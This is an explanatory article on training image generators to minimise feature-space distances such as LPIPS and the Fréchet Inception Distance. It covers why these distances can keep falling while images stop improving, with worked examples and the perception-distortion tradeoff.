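# What happens when an image generator is trained to minimise a distance measured by another neural network

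## Training a generator against a distance measured by another network

An image generator is a neural network that turns random noise, often with a label or text prompt, into a picture. Training one requires a number that goes down as the pictures get better, but nobody has a formula for how real a picture looks to a person. A common substitute uses a second neural network, already trained for another task such as recognising objects. The second network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the generator until the lists for its pictures resemble those for real photographs.

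The method often produces better images, but the measured distance can also keep falling while the pictures stop improving or develop obvious defects.

### How the gradient reaches the generator

Researchers call the second network an encoder and the numbers it outputs features. Inception-v3, a widely used encoder, began as a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. The network outputs 2,048 features per picture. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, so the features are a heavily condensed description of it. A feature-space distance is any distance between features rather than pixels.

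Suppose the generator $G$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and receives noise $z$. It produces an image $x = G_\theta(z)$, the encoder $\phi$ turns the image into features $f = \phi(x)$, and a formula compares those features with the features of real images and returns a single number, the loss $L$. Software then works backwards along the same chain to find how $L$ would respond to a small change in each parameter:

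$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor of this gradient comes from the encoder and converts a desired change in features into a change in pixels. The optimiser then moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.

Suppose each list contains just one number. The generator outputs $x = \theta$, the encoder triples its input, and the real image has the feature 6. At $\theta = 1$ the loss is $(3-6)^2 = 9$ and the gradient is $2 \times (-3) \times 3 \times 1 = -18$. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.05 moves $\theta$ to 1.9, and the loss drops to $(5.7-6)^2 = 0.09$.

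The encoder is frozen, meaning that the training step doesn't change it, so it still triples its input afterwards. If training could also alter the encoder to reduce the loss, the encoder might end up giving every picture the same features, and the distance would reach zero without any change in the pictures.

None of this needs special machinery. Inception-v3 passes gradients back to its input, as Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, pointed out, and from there they continue into whatever network made the image. (The obstacle at the time was speed: a naive calculation could add ten days to a training run.)

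### One output against one reference image

In some tasks, each output has a correct answer to be compared with. For example, a network that enlarges small photographs can train on photographs whose large versions already exist, and use those as references. The simplest feature loss for such a task is the squared difference between two lists of features, $\lVert \phi(\hat{x}) - \phi(x) \rVert^2$, where $\phi(\hat{x})$ lists the features of the output $\hat{x}$ and $\phi(x)$ those of the reference $x$. By 2018 researchers were using losses of this kind, which they called "perceptual losses", for style transfer, enlargement and image synthesis, with features from a classifier called VGG.

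How perceptual they really were was the question behind Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Their answer included a new distance, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

The encoder processes an image in layers. Layer $l$ holds a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list so that its squares sum to one (the hat in $\hat y$ marks this scaling), then subtracts one image's list from the other's at the same position. It multiplies each channel's difference by a weight $w_l$, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over positions and sums over layers.

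The weights are the "learned" part. In the standard version, the encoder stays frozen and training fits only the weights (1,472 for VGG) to human judgements. A small extra network takes the distances from a reference image to two distorted copies and predicts which copy people found closer. Training adjusts the weights to improve that prediction while keeping them from going negative. With AlexNet, an older classifier, about half of the weights came out at zero, so those channels don't contribute to the distance.

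### The comparison with human judgements

The argument for comparing features was that pixel distances rank similarity poorly, because a squared pixel difference treats each pixel as independent of its neighbours. For example, blurring a photograph changes its look a lot even though the pixel values change little.

To test how well distance measures match human judgement, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two altered copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 choices on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at roughly three seconds each. Some copies came from ordinary distortions such as noise, blur, shifts and compression, alone or in pairs. Others came from 96 small networks built to produce typical neural-network artefacts, and a separate test group came from working algorithms for enlargement, deblurring, colouring and frame interpolation.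 The patches were small so that people would focus on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture showed.

Every test example had five judgements, and a measure earned credit for each person it agreed with. Guessing would score 50.

| Measure | Agreement with people, all tests (%) | Outputs of working algorithms only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel difference (L2) | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| SSIM, a classic hand-designed measure | 63.1 | 59.8 |
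| Encoder with random, untrained weights | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Three trained classifiers, no fitting to people | 67.0–68.9 | 62.6–65.0 |
| LPIPS with fitted channel weights | 69.2–70.0 | 64.1–65.3 |
| One person against the others | 73.9 | 69.5 |

The human figure is low because people disagree. If four out of five people prefer one copy, two people drawn from that group agree on average 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while a rule that always picked the majority's choice would score 80%. A metric could therefore score higher than the human 73.9%. LPIPS closed about six-tenths of the gap between pixel distance and the human score.

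The gain is real but uneven. On colouring, plain pixel distance (63.5) agreed with people more often than VGG features did, with fitted weights (62.5) or without (60.2). When Zhang and colleagues fitted all of AlexNet to the judgements, instead of only the channel weights, agreement rose on the distortions used in training but fell on the working algorithms, from 65.0 for the original classifier to 64.3.

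People in the study compared patches that existing distortions and algorithms had produced. A larger gap, for the use of LPIPS as a loss, is that the study did not test how people judge the output of a generator trained to minimise the finished metric. Agreement of about 70% on the existing patches does not guarantee similar agreement on that output.

### One set of images against another

A generator asked for "a dog" has no single right answer to match. What it can match is a collection: its dogs, taken together, should resemble photographs of dogs taken together. The usual measure for this is the Fréchet distance. It summarises each collection by the mean $\mu$ of its features and their covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

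$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \left[\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}\,\right]$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix and the root is a matrix square root. With a single feature, the covariances shrink to the squared standard deviations $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$. The second term, in square brackets, becomes $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2-2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, which is a perfect square, and the whole formula reduces to

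$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

If two real images have feature values of 2 and 6, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2. If two generated images have values of 5 and 7, their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 1. The distance between the two sets is $(4-6)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 5$. This calculation doesn't pair generated images with real ones or score images individually. Lowering every generated value by 2 would remove the first term and leave a distance of 1, because the generated images would still vary too little.

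The two terms can be interpreted in a similar way when there are thousands of features. In a simplified example from Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, one feature counts heads and another counts eyes. The first term would then compare the average number of each, and the second would compare how heads and eyes vary and occur together.

The Fréchet distance became standard with one encoder, Inception-v3. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) computed the distance on that network's last pooling layer, using 50,000 generated images, and named it the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A lower FID is better. For practical reasons, they used only means and covariances. To check the measure, they damaged photographs of faces with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirling, or mixed in unrelated pictures, and FID rose with the damage every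 time.

FID has an awkward scale. On ImageNet the convention is to compare against the training photographs, and Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found that 50,000 real photographs from the separate validation set score 1.68, not zero. Other encoders give raw values that differ by orders of magnitude. To make them comparable, they divide by the score of the real validation images:

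$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

Real validation images have an FDr of exactly 1 under any encoder. An FDr of 2 means that the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation images are. Generated images can also score below 1, which means that they are statistically closer to the training set than the validation images are, but not necessarily that they look more real.

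FDr6 is the average of this ratio over six encoders. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes FDr3 by averaging over only three of them, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. Generators are usually trained with the other three, SigLIP, Inception and MAE, so FDr3 is a score from held-out encoders, meaning ones not used in training. The last column below gives the ratios Yang and colleagues measured for pMF-B, a small published generator, before any training on a Fréchet distance.

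| Encoder | What it trained on | Features | In FDr3 | FDr of pMF-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Labelled photographs | 2,048 | no | 1.98 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | Self-supervision, then labels | 1,024 | yes | 1.93 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 1,024 | yes | 10.13 |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden parts of pictures | 1,024 | no | 13.81 |
| SigLIP2 | Pictures with text | 1,152 | no | 31.03 |
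| CLIP | Pictures with text | 1,024 | yes | 23.30 |

The average of all six ratios is 13.70, and the average for the three held-out encoders is about 11.8. The individual ratios vary widely. The same generated images are about twice as far from the training set as real photographs when measured with Inception, and thirty-one times as far when measured with SigLIP2. Because FDr6 is an average, encoders with large ratios dominate it, and Inception contributes barely 2% of the total here. Yang and colleagues do not offer FDr6 as a replacement for human evaluation. It compares only means and covariances, and a different choice of encoders would give a different number.

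### Choosing by a score and training on it

For most of FID's history, researchers used it to choose among generators trained with some other loss. Heusel and colleagues already did this. They trained their generators to compete with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and used FID to help set learning rates and decide when to stop. The practice spread, and researchers now consider a generator with a lower FID better, as Lee and Kim (2026) observe in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, so FID influences which architecture, sampling method and settings they choose.

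Even mere choosing can mislead. Lee and Kim took Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps, and compared its output with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. More steps raised the score from ImageReward, a learned model that rates single images, and yet FID got worse. Two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along one direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The extra steps had moved the generated set further towards the simple end. FID was registering a genuine difference between the two collections, just not a difference in how good each picture was. (ImageReward is itself a learned score, so this is a conflict between two instruments and not a verdict from people.)

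Using the score as the loss optimises for it much more strongly than using it to choose among trained generators. Picking the best of twenty generators by FID can only yield one of those twenty, all of which were trained on another objective. Training on the score adjusts every parameter of the generator to lower the score, tens of thousands of times. The generator can end up producing pictures that no other loss would have led to, including pictures with flaws that the distance does not register.

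In 2020, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID to the ordinary loss of several generators and asked whether this would improve the images or teach the generators to "fool FID". They estimated FID from 128 images at a time, but a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands. Yang and colleagues were the first to train on the Fréchet distance at full scale, in 2026.

Most of the recent work applies the loss to one-step generators. A typical diffusion model needs many denoising passes per image. JiT-L, one of the models in these experiments, runs its network up to 200 times, while a one-step generator such as pMF-B runs its network once. Using a single pass makes generation fast and gives the gradient a short path from the encoder back to the generator's parameters. The training is usually post-training, which starts from a finished generator and continues with the feature-space distance as the new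 loss. If the finished generator already worked in one step, images made from the same noise before and after post-training can be compared directly.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. A feature-space distance used for training is an obvious candidate for this problem, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that post-training on Fréchet distances improved the pictures across several families of generator. Gao and colleagues found that the distance used in training can keep improving while image quality and the scores from other encoders stall or get worse. The two findings are compatible because the pictures can improve early in a run and then stall or get worse as training continues. The remaining questions are when a falling distance stops indicating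 better pictures and how an outside observer could tell.

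## How the distance can fall while the image gets worse

Real images score well on a feature-space distance. An output identical to its reference has the same features, so the feature loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The Fréchet distance would also be zero if generated images followed exactly the same distribution as real ones. (Reward maximisation is different, because a generated picture may earn a higher reward than any photograph.) But worse outputs can also score at or near zero, and lowering the distance then does not steer the generator away from them.

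Real photographs score slightly above the minimum distance, because any two finite collections differ a little. When Yang and colleagues trained the largest model from each of three generator families on FID, all three reached 0.72, compared with 1.68 for real validation photographs. Yet they conclude that generated ImageNet pictures still fall short of real ones.

### Changes that leave the features as they were

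Inception-v3 reduces 196,608 pixel values to 2,048 features. If a small change $\delta$ turns the image $x$ into $x+\delta$, then

$$\phi(x+\delta)\approx\phi(x)+J\delta$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature responds to that pixel value. A change $\delta$ to the image leaves every feature, and therefore the distance, unchanged to first order if $J\delta=0$. This is a system of 2,048 equations in 196,608 unknowns, so its solutions, called blind directions, form a space of at least 194,560 dimensions around every image. If the encoder is smooth, halving a change in one of these directions cuts any remaining effect on the features to about a quarter, so the effect of a small change is negligible.

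*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a network with a single smooth output, such as a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a goose. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the pictures with equal confidence form a surface with only one dimension fewer than the space of all pictures. The gradient is at right angles to that surface, so it does not push the picture along the surface towards either better or worse pictures.

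The count of 194,560 doesn't measure what people notice. Many of these directions may be faint noise, and features are used precisely because they are insensitive to some changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, argue that the exact location of fine detail matters little to how similar two images look. A pixel loss penalises every misplaced detail, so a network that cannot determine the right place averages all the likely ones and produces a blur. Features that change little when details shift slightly reduce that penalty.

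What an encoder discards depends partly on its training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that classification training teaches an encoder to represent features that predict the label, but not necessarily everything that distinguishes one class from another. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) reconstructed images from the features of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoder families that differ only in their training objective. They found that encoders trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more image information than those trained on tasks such as matching pictures with text.

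### What pictures with equal features look like

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Of these, 1,000 are class scores and the rest play no part in the classification. They combined the class scores from one image with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of the widely used ResNet18. On ResNet152, which can't be run backwards, a gradient search found similar examples whose class scores matched closely. Class scores carry less information than the features one layer earlier, which FID uses, so this is weaker evidence about FID than about classifiers.

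Dosovitskiy and Brox tried to reconstruct photographs from their AlexNet features. They measured the error in both features and pixels, scaling each so that 100% is the average distance between two different test images. An earlier method by Mahendran and Vedaldi searched directly for an image with the right features, with a mild preference for smoothness. At AlexNet's last layer, its feature error was only 9%, but its pixel error was 84%, nearly as high as for an unrelated photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox's own method, which also trained against a discriminator, had a feature error of 29% and a pixel error of 63%. At all four layers they compared, the earlier method had the lower feature error but the higher pixel error.

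In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed such images to people. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They made each one by starting from white noise and changing its pixels by gradient descent until the activations matched, with the network frozen. People then sorted the images into 16 categories.

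For all ten object-recognition networks tested, people recognised fewer of the metamers made from later stages, and did little better than chance on those from the latest stages. Many of these latest-stage images resembled noise, although the networks still classified them correctly. Four encoders trained without labels gave similar results, so the problem isn't limited to classifiers. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer metamers than photographs.

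Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network. This supports using held-out encoders, since a second encoder may detect a defect that the first one misses, although both may also be insensitive to the same changes.

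Visible changes other than noise can also leave a unit's response intact. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from a starting picture while preserving the response of one unit in a network. The search mostly altered brightness and contrast when it maximised the difference in pixels, and mainly altered texture and pose when it maximised the difference in middle or late layers.

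Training may be able to reach such images gradually. Balasubramanian and colleagues moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, removing from each step the part that would change the classifier's confidence in "goose". The final picture looked like a dog, but the classifier remained highly confident throughout that it was a goose. Confidence also stayed high for images on the straight line between the original photograph and the final picture. However, keeping one number constant is much easier than keeping all 2,048 numbers in a feature vector constant, so these results don't prove that equally dramatic paths exist for the full vector.

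### Faint patterns with large effects

Encoders can also respond strongly to changes that people barely notice. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that a classifier labels them differently even though they look unchanged to a person. Attackers usually find them by changing the pixels along the gradient, which is at right angles to the directions that don't change the output.

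A faint pattern can change a feature a lot because small changes to many pixel values add up. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of equal size $m$, some positive and some negative. Changing every value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, with the sign chosen to match its weight, moves the feature by $nm\varepsilon$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the feature typically moves by $\sqrt{n}\,m\varepsilon$. For 196,608 values, the matched pattern moves the feature about 443 times as far as random noise of equal strength. If the weights alternate in sign between neighbouring pixels, the matched pattern is high-frequency, meaning it varies rapidly across the image.

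Everyday edits can also change the features an encoder computes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and brightness and contrast adjustments, to the inputs of six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta. They judged the encoders generally not robust to these edits.

A squared feature loss weights each error by the square of the encoder's sensitivity to it. If an encoder responds ten times as strongly to one pattern as to another, the first adds 100 times as much to the loss as an equal amount of the second. A small amount of the first pattern can also cancel the feature error from a larger amount of the second. Gao and colleagues show that multiplying all features by $c$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$. By the same arithmetic, a single feature on a large scale can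 dominate the total. The directional version of the distance in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* measures how much a chosen feature direction contributes, which the usual single number does not show.

Making an encoder less sensitive to faint patterns doesn't necessarily remove its blind directions. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter what a picture shows but not the classifier's answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe earlier work on handwritten digits in which a classifier was mathematically guaranteed 87% accuracy under any change up to a certain size. Researchers found changes within that size that reduced its agreement with people to 60%.

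Feather and colleagues found that people recognised more metamers from networks trained on adversarial examples. This seems to conflict with Jacobsen's result, but the two experiments tested different things. Jacobsen looked for the worst change within a small distance of a picture, whereas Feather and colleagues began from noise and accepted any image whose activations matched. Among adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were, so an encoder's robustness score is a poor guide to what it ignores.

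### Sets of images that share a mean and a covariance

Even if an encoder kept all the information in each image, the Fréchet distance would still miss some changes in the features, because it compares only their means and covariances. Gao and colleagues explain the formula geometrically, representing each collection of features by a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with the same mean and covariance. The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one Gaussian into the other.

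The replacement can hide a large difference. Suppose a feature of real images follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the generated images, the same feature is always either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal chance. Its mean is also 0 and its standard deviation is also 1, so

$$\mathrm{FD}=(0-0)^2+(1-1)^2=0$$

If the feature measured background brightness, most real backgrounds would have medium brightness, while every generated one would be fairly dark or fairly bright. If the distributions are not replaced by Gaussians, the smallest mean squared change that turns one into the other is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40.

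With Inception, the distance compares 2,048 means and 2,098,176 distinct entries of the covariance table, about 2.1 million numbers in total. A set of 50,000 images has 102.4 million feature values, so the features can change in roughly 100 million independent small ways without altering the means or covariances. Pixels can also change without affecting the features. A few badly drawn images can leave the distance unchanged if the rest of the set offsets their effect on the means and covariances.

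### Why blindness alone does not cause harm

A distance that ignores some errors might simply leave them as they are. For one simple case, a short proof shows that this is the worst that can happen. Let the encoder be linear, $\phi(x)=Wx$, where $W$ is a fixed table of weights, and let training adjust every pixel freely. Let $x^*$ be the reference and $\delta$ the shortest step from the output $x$ that makes the features match exactly. Then

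$$\lVert x^*-x\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\lVert x^*-(x+\delta)\rVert^2$$

The shortest step doesn't move along any blind direction, because that would lengthen the step without changing the features. The features match after the step, so any remaining difference from the reference lies entirely along blind directions. This difference is at right angles to the step, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared pixel distance to the reference falls by exactly the squared length of the step and can never rise. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches the same point.

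Something else has to go wrong for the image to get worse, in the sense of a larger pixel distance. For example, the generator may be unable to make the shortest step. Consider an image with two pixels and an encoder that outputs the single feature $x_1+10x_2$. The reference is $(1,1)$, with feature 11, and the output is $(0,1)$, with feature 10. Suppose the generator can only add multiples of $(-1,\,0.2)$ to its output. Adding this vector once lowers the feature by 1 through the first pixel and raises it by 2 through the second, so the features match, but both pixels have moved away from the reference.

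| Output | Feature | Feature error | Pixel distance to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: $(0,\,1)$ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixels free, shortest step: $(0.0099,\,1.0990)$ | 11 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Restricted generator after training: $(-1,\,1.2)$ | 11 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Also within the restricted generator's reach: $(1,\,0.8)$ | 9 | 2 | 0.2 |

The last row is the most troubling because training moves the restricted generator away from an image close to the reference. The generator could have made that image by moving in the opposite direction, but the image's feature error is twice the error at the start. Changing the pixels directly helps little either. The shortest step that removes the whole feature error removes only half a percent of the pixel distance, and it mostly changes the pixel that was already right.

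Real generators are restricted too, if less severely. Training changes their parameters, and each parameter affects many pixels in many images. If $J_G$ records how the pixels respond to the parameters, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the image by approximately

$$\Delta x\approx-\eta\,J_GJ_G^{\top}\nabla_xL$$

If every pixel could be adjusted independently, $J_GJ_G^{\top}$ would be the identity matrix and the image would move along the negative gradient. In a generator, this matrix changes the direction of movement and can add a component along a blind direction. The small generator pMF-B has 118 million parameters, too few to adjust independently all 9.8 billion pixel values in 50,000 pictures.

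A nonlinear encoder can make the image worse even when each pixel can be adjusted independently. Let $x$ be the contrast across an edge, positive if the left side is brighter and negative if the right side is. Suppose the encoder outputs $|x|$, the strength of the edge regardless of its direction. Two units of a kind found in most image networks, which pass positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, can compute this. If the reference has an edge of 1 and the output has a faint edge in the wrong direction, $-0.2$, gradient descent strengthens the wrong edge until it reaches $-1$. The feature error falls from 0.8 to 0, while the pixel distance rises from 1.2 to 2.

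Pixel distance is an imperfect measure of image quality in all these examples. An image can move closer to its reference in pixels and still look worse, for instance if training replaces a large, smooth error with a smaller but more visible pattern. The linear result therefore rules out only an increase in pixel distance.

### When the generator cannot reach zero

Most generators can't bring the distance to zero, so some errors remain. The encoder's sensitivity to each error determines which ones. Suppose the encoder outputs two pixel values, with the second multiplied by 10. For pixel errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the loss is then $e_1^2+100e_2^2$. If the generator can reduce one error only by increasing the other, so that $e_1+e_2=1$, the loss is lowest when $e_1$ is about 0.99 and $e_2$ about 0.01. A squared pixel loss would be lowest when both errors are 0.5.

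The lopsided result looks better if people care far more about the second pixel than the first, and this possibility is the argument for training on features at all. But the image looks worse if they care more about the first pixel, because training made it less accurate in order to improve the second.

Sensitivity also affects the order in which errors disappear. In the same two-pixel encoder, with free pixels and a learning rate of 0.004, each step of gradient descent multiplies the second error by 0.2 and the first by 0.992. After ten steps, the second error is almost gone, while 92% of the first remains. If encoders and people agree about the largest errors but disagree about the smaller ones, pictures would improve quickly at first, then stop improving or get worse while the distance continued to fall. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which a fixed encoder penalises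 some differences only weakly, and a generator trained for long enough specialises to that encoder while those differences persist.

### How often training finds the bad solutions

The mathematics shows that bad solutions exist and that gradient descent can reach them in small examples, but not how likely a full-size generator is to reach them. Most of the evidence from real encoders comes from deliberate searches. Feather and colleagues started from noise, and Balasubramanian and colleagues chose a dog as the destination. Gao and colleagues searched directly for a noise pattern that lowers FID when added to a generator's pictures, and the one they found is visible. Post-training, by contrast, starts from a generator that already makes plausible pictures and usually changes it in small steps.

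The kind of restriction that forced the two-pixel generator into a worse image may also keep a real generator from producing many other bad images. Dosovitskiy and Brox argue that many unnatural images share a feature vector with each natural one, so training on features needs some additional pressure towards natural images. A trained generator supplies part of that pressure, because it may be unable to produce most of the noise-like metamers without large changes to its parameters. Whether these restrictions do more good than harm depends on the encoder, the starting generator, the learning rate and the length of training, and can only be determined by experiment.

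## What changes when the objective is measured in pixels

People call pMF-B a pixel-space generator because it outputs pixels directly. Latent-space generators output a smaller grid of numbers, called latents, that a separate decoder network turns into a picture. These terms describe a generator's output, not its training loss. When Yang and colleagues post-trained pMF-B on Fréchet distances, the loss compared features of the images rather than their pixels.

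A pixel-space objective is a loss computed on pixel values. It can compare each output with its own target, or one set of images with another.

| Training method | Generator outputs | Loss compares | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging photographs with squared pixel error | Pixels | Pixels | One reference per output |
| Enlarging photographs with LPIPS | Pixels | Features | One reference per output |
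| Ordinary training of JiT, a diffusion model | Pixels | Pixels | One photograph per noisy input |
| Ordinary training of SiT, another diffusion model | Latents | Latents | One photograph per noisy input |
| Post-training pMF on Fréchet distances | Pixels | Features | A whole set |
| Post-training iMF on Fréchet distances | Latents | Features | A whole set |

Whether a generator outputs latents or pixels matters less than it might seem. In figures compiled by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation*, post-training on Fréchet distances cut FDr6 from 8.39 to 2.45 for iMF-XL, which outputs latents, and from 6.87 to 1.89 for pMF-H, which outputs pixels. Pixel-space models can also score well under ordinary diffusion. *There Is No VAE* describes one with an FID of 1.58, slightly below the 1.68 of real validation photographs.

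### Blur at the lowest squared error

Comparing an output with its reference pixel by pixel avoids the main problem with encoders, that they discard information. Two images at zero pixel distance are identical, so an output with zero loss has no errors. A pixel loss also brings a restricted generator closer to the reference. In the earlier two-pixel example, a feature loss drove the restricted generator to a point 2.01 away from the reference, while a squared pixel loss would lead it to about $(0.96,\,0.81)$, only 0.2 away.

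But few tasks let a network reach zero. Many different large photographs shrink to the same small one, so a network that enlarges the small one can't know which large one it came from. Suppose that a pixel in the original is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A guess of 0 is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5, and a guess of 1 does no better. A guess of 0.5 is always wrong, but its squared error is always 0.25. More generally, for an uncertain value $x$ and a guess $a$,

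$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-a)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(x)+\big(a-\mathbb{E}[x]\big)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the guess $a$, and it is zero when $a$ is the mean. The best output under squared error is therefore the conditional mean, which is the average of all originals that fit the input, weighted by their probability.

The average of the possible original images is blurry. For example, a row of eight pixels might switch from black (0) to white (1) after the third, fourth or fifth pixel, with equal probability. The possible rows all have a sharp edge, but their average is 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, 1, which changes gradually from black to white.

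*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) demonstrates the effect on pictures with added noise. Each picture consists of 100 small tiles chosen from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images. The denoiser with the lowest possible squared error produced blurry digits, although the originals were black and white.

They also tried a loss that does not favour averaging. The loss is 1 for any output that differs from the original and 0 for an exact match, so the best strategy is to output the single most probable original. The results were sharp, but as the noise increased, more and more of them were blank, which distorted the collection in a different way. Because the blanks in the collection are all the same image, that image is 5,400 times as probable as any one digit image before the noisy image is taken into account.

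### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli prove that this conflict is general. They define "distortion" as the average dissimilarity between outputs and their references, under any measure that is zero for identical images, and "perceptual quality" as how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of natural images. An algorithm that ignored its input and returned random photographs could have perfect perceptual quality and terrible distortion.

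Their perception-distortion function gives the best realism available at each level of accuracy:

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

Here $Y$ is the damaged input, $X$ the original and $\hat X$ the output. $\Delta$ measures distortion and $d$ measures the difference between two distributions. The minimum is over all algorithms, including randomised ones.

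The black-or-white pixel is simple enough to calculate in full if the input contains no information about it. An algorithm can output grey, which is accurate on average but never occurs in an original. It can also pick black or white at random, or mix the two strategies. The last column shows how often an ideal observer, shown either an original pixel or an output with equal chance, correctly identifies which it is.

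| Share of grey outputs | Expected squared error | Observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

No strategy does better at any of these error levels. Reaching perfect realism doubles the squared error.

The conflict remains when features replace pixels. Blau and Michaeli prove that if a task loses information and exactly one algorithm minimises the distortion, its outputs can match the natural distribution only by coincidence, and an arbitrarily small change in the images or the damage can break the match. A feature loss may have several minimisers, because an encoder can give different images the same features. In that case, they prove that at least one minimiser produces outputs with the wrong distribution.

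*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes, however, that the size of the conflict depends on the chosen distortion and measure of realism. A feature loss may therefore still give up less realism than squared pixel error does. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes later work that extends the framework to compression, where the number of bits is a third quantity.

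The theorems concern tasks where each output can be compared with a reference image, so they don't apply to a generator that makes a picture of a dog from noise. In Blau and Michaeli's framework, a distance between sets of images, such as FID, measures realism.

### Weak guidance on fine detail

Blur has a second cause, which applies even when the original is known. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with slow waves for the broad shapes and fast waves for fine detail. In natural photographs the fast waves are much weaker. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) argue in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* that squared error gives little guidance about these weak components.

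The derivation, in their *Supplementary Material for On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, rests on Parseval's theorem. For errors $e_n$ at $N$ pixels in a row, with $F[e]_k$ the strength of the error at frequency $k$,

$$\sum_{n}|e_n|^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big|F[e]_k\big|^2$$

Each frequency adds the square of its own error to the loss. If the broad shapes have strength 100 and the texture has strength 1, omitting the texture adds $1^2=1$, while getting the shapes wrong by 10% adds $10^2=100$. Training will therefore correct the shapes first, even if a person would notice the missing texture more.

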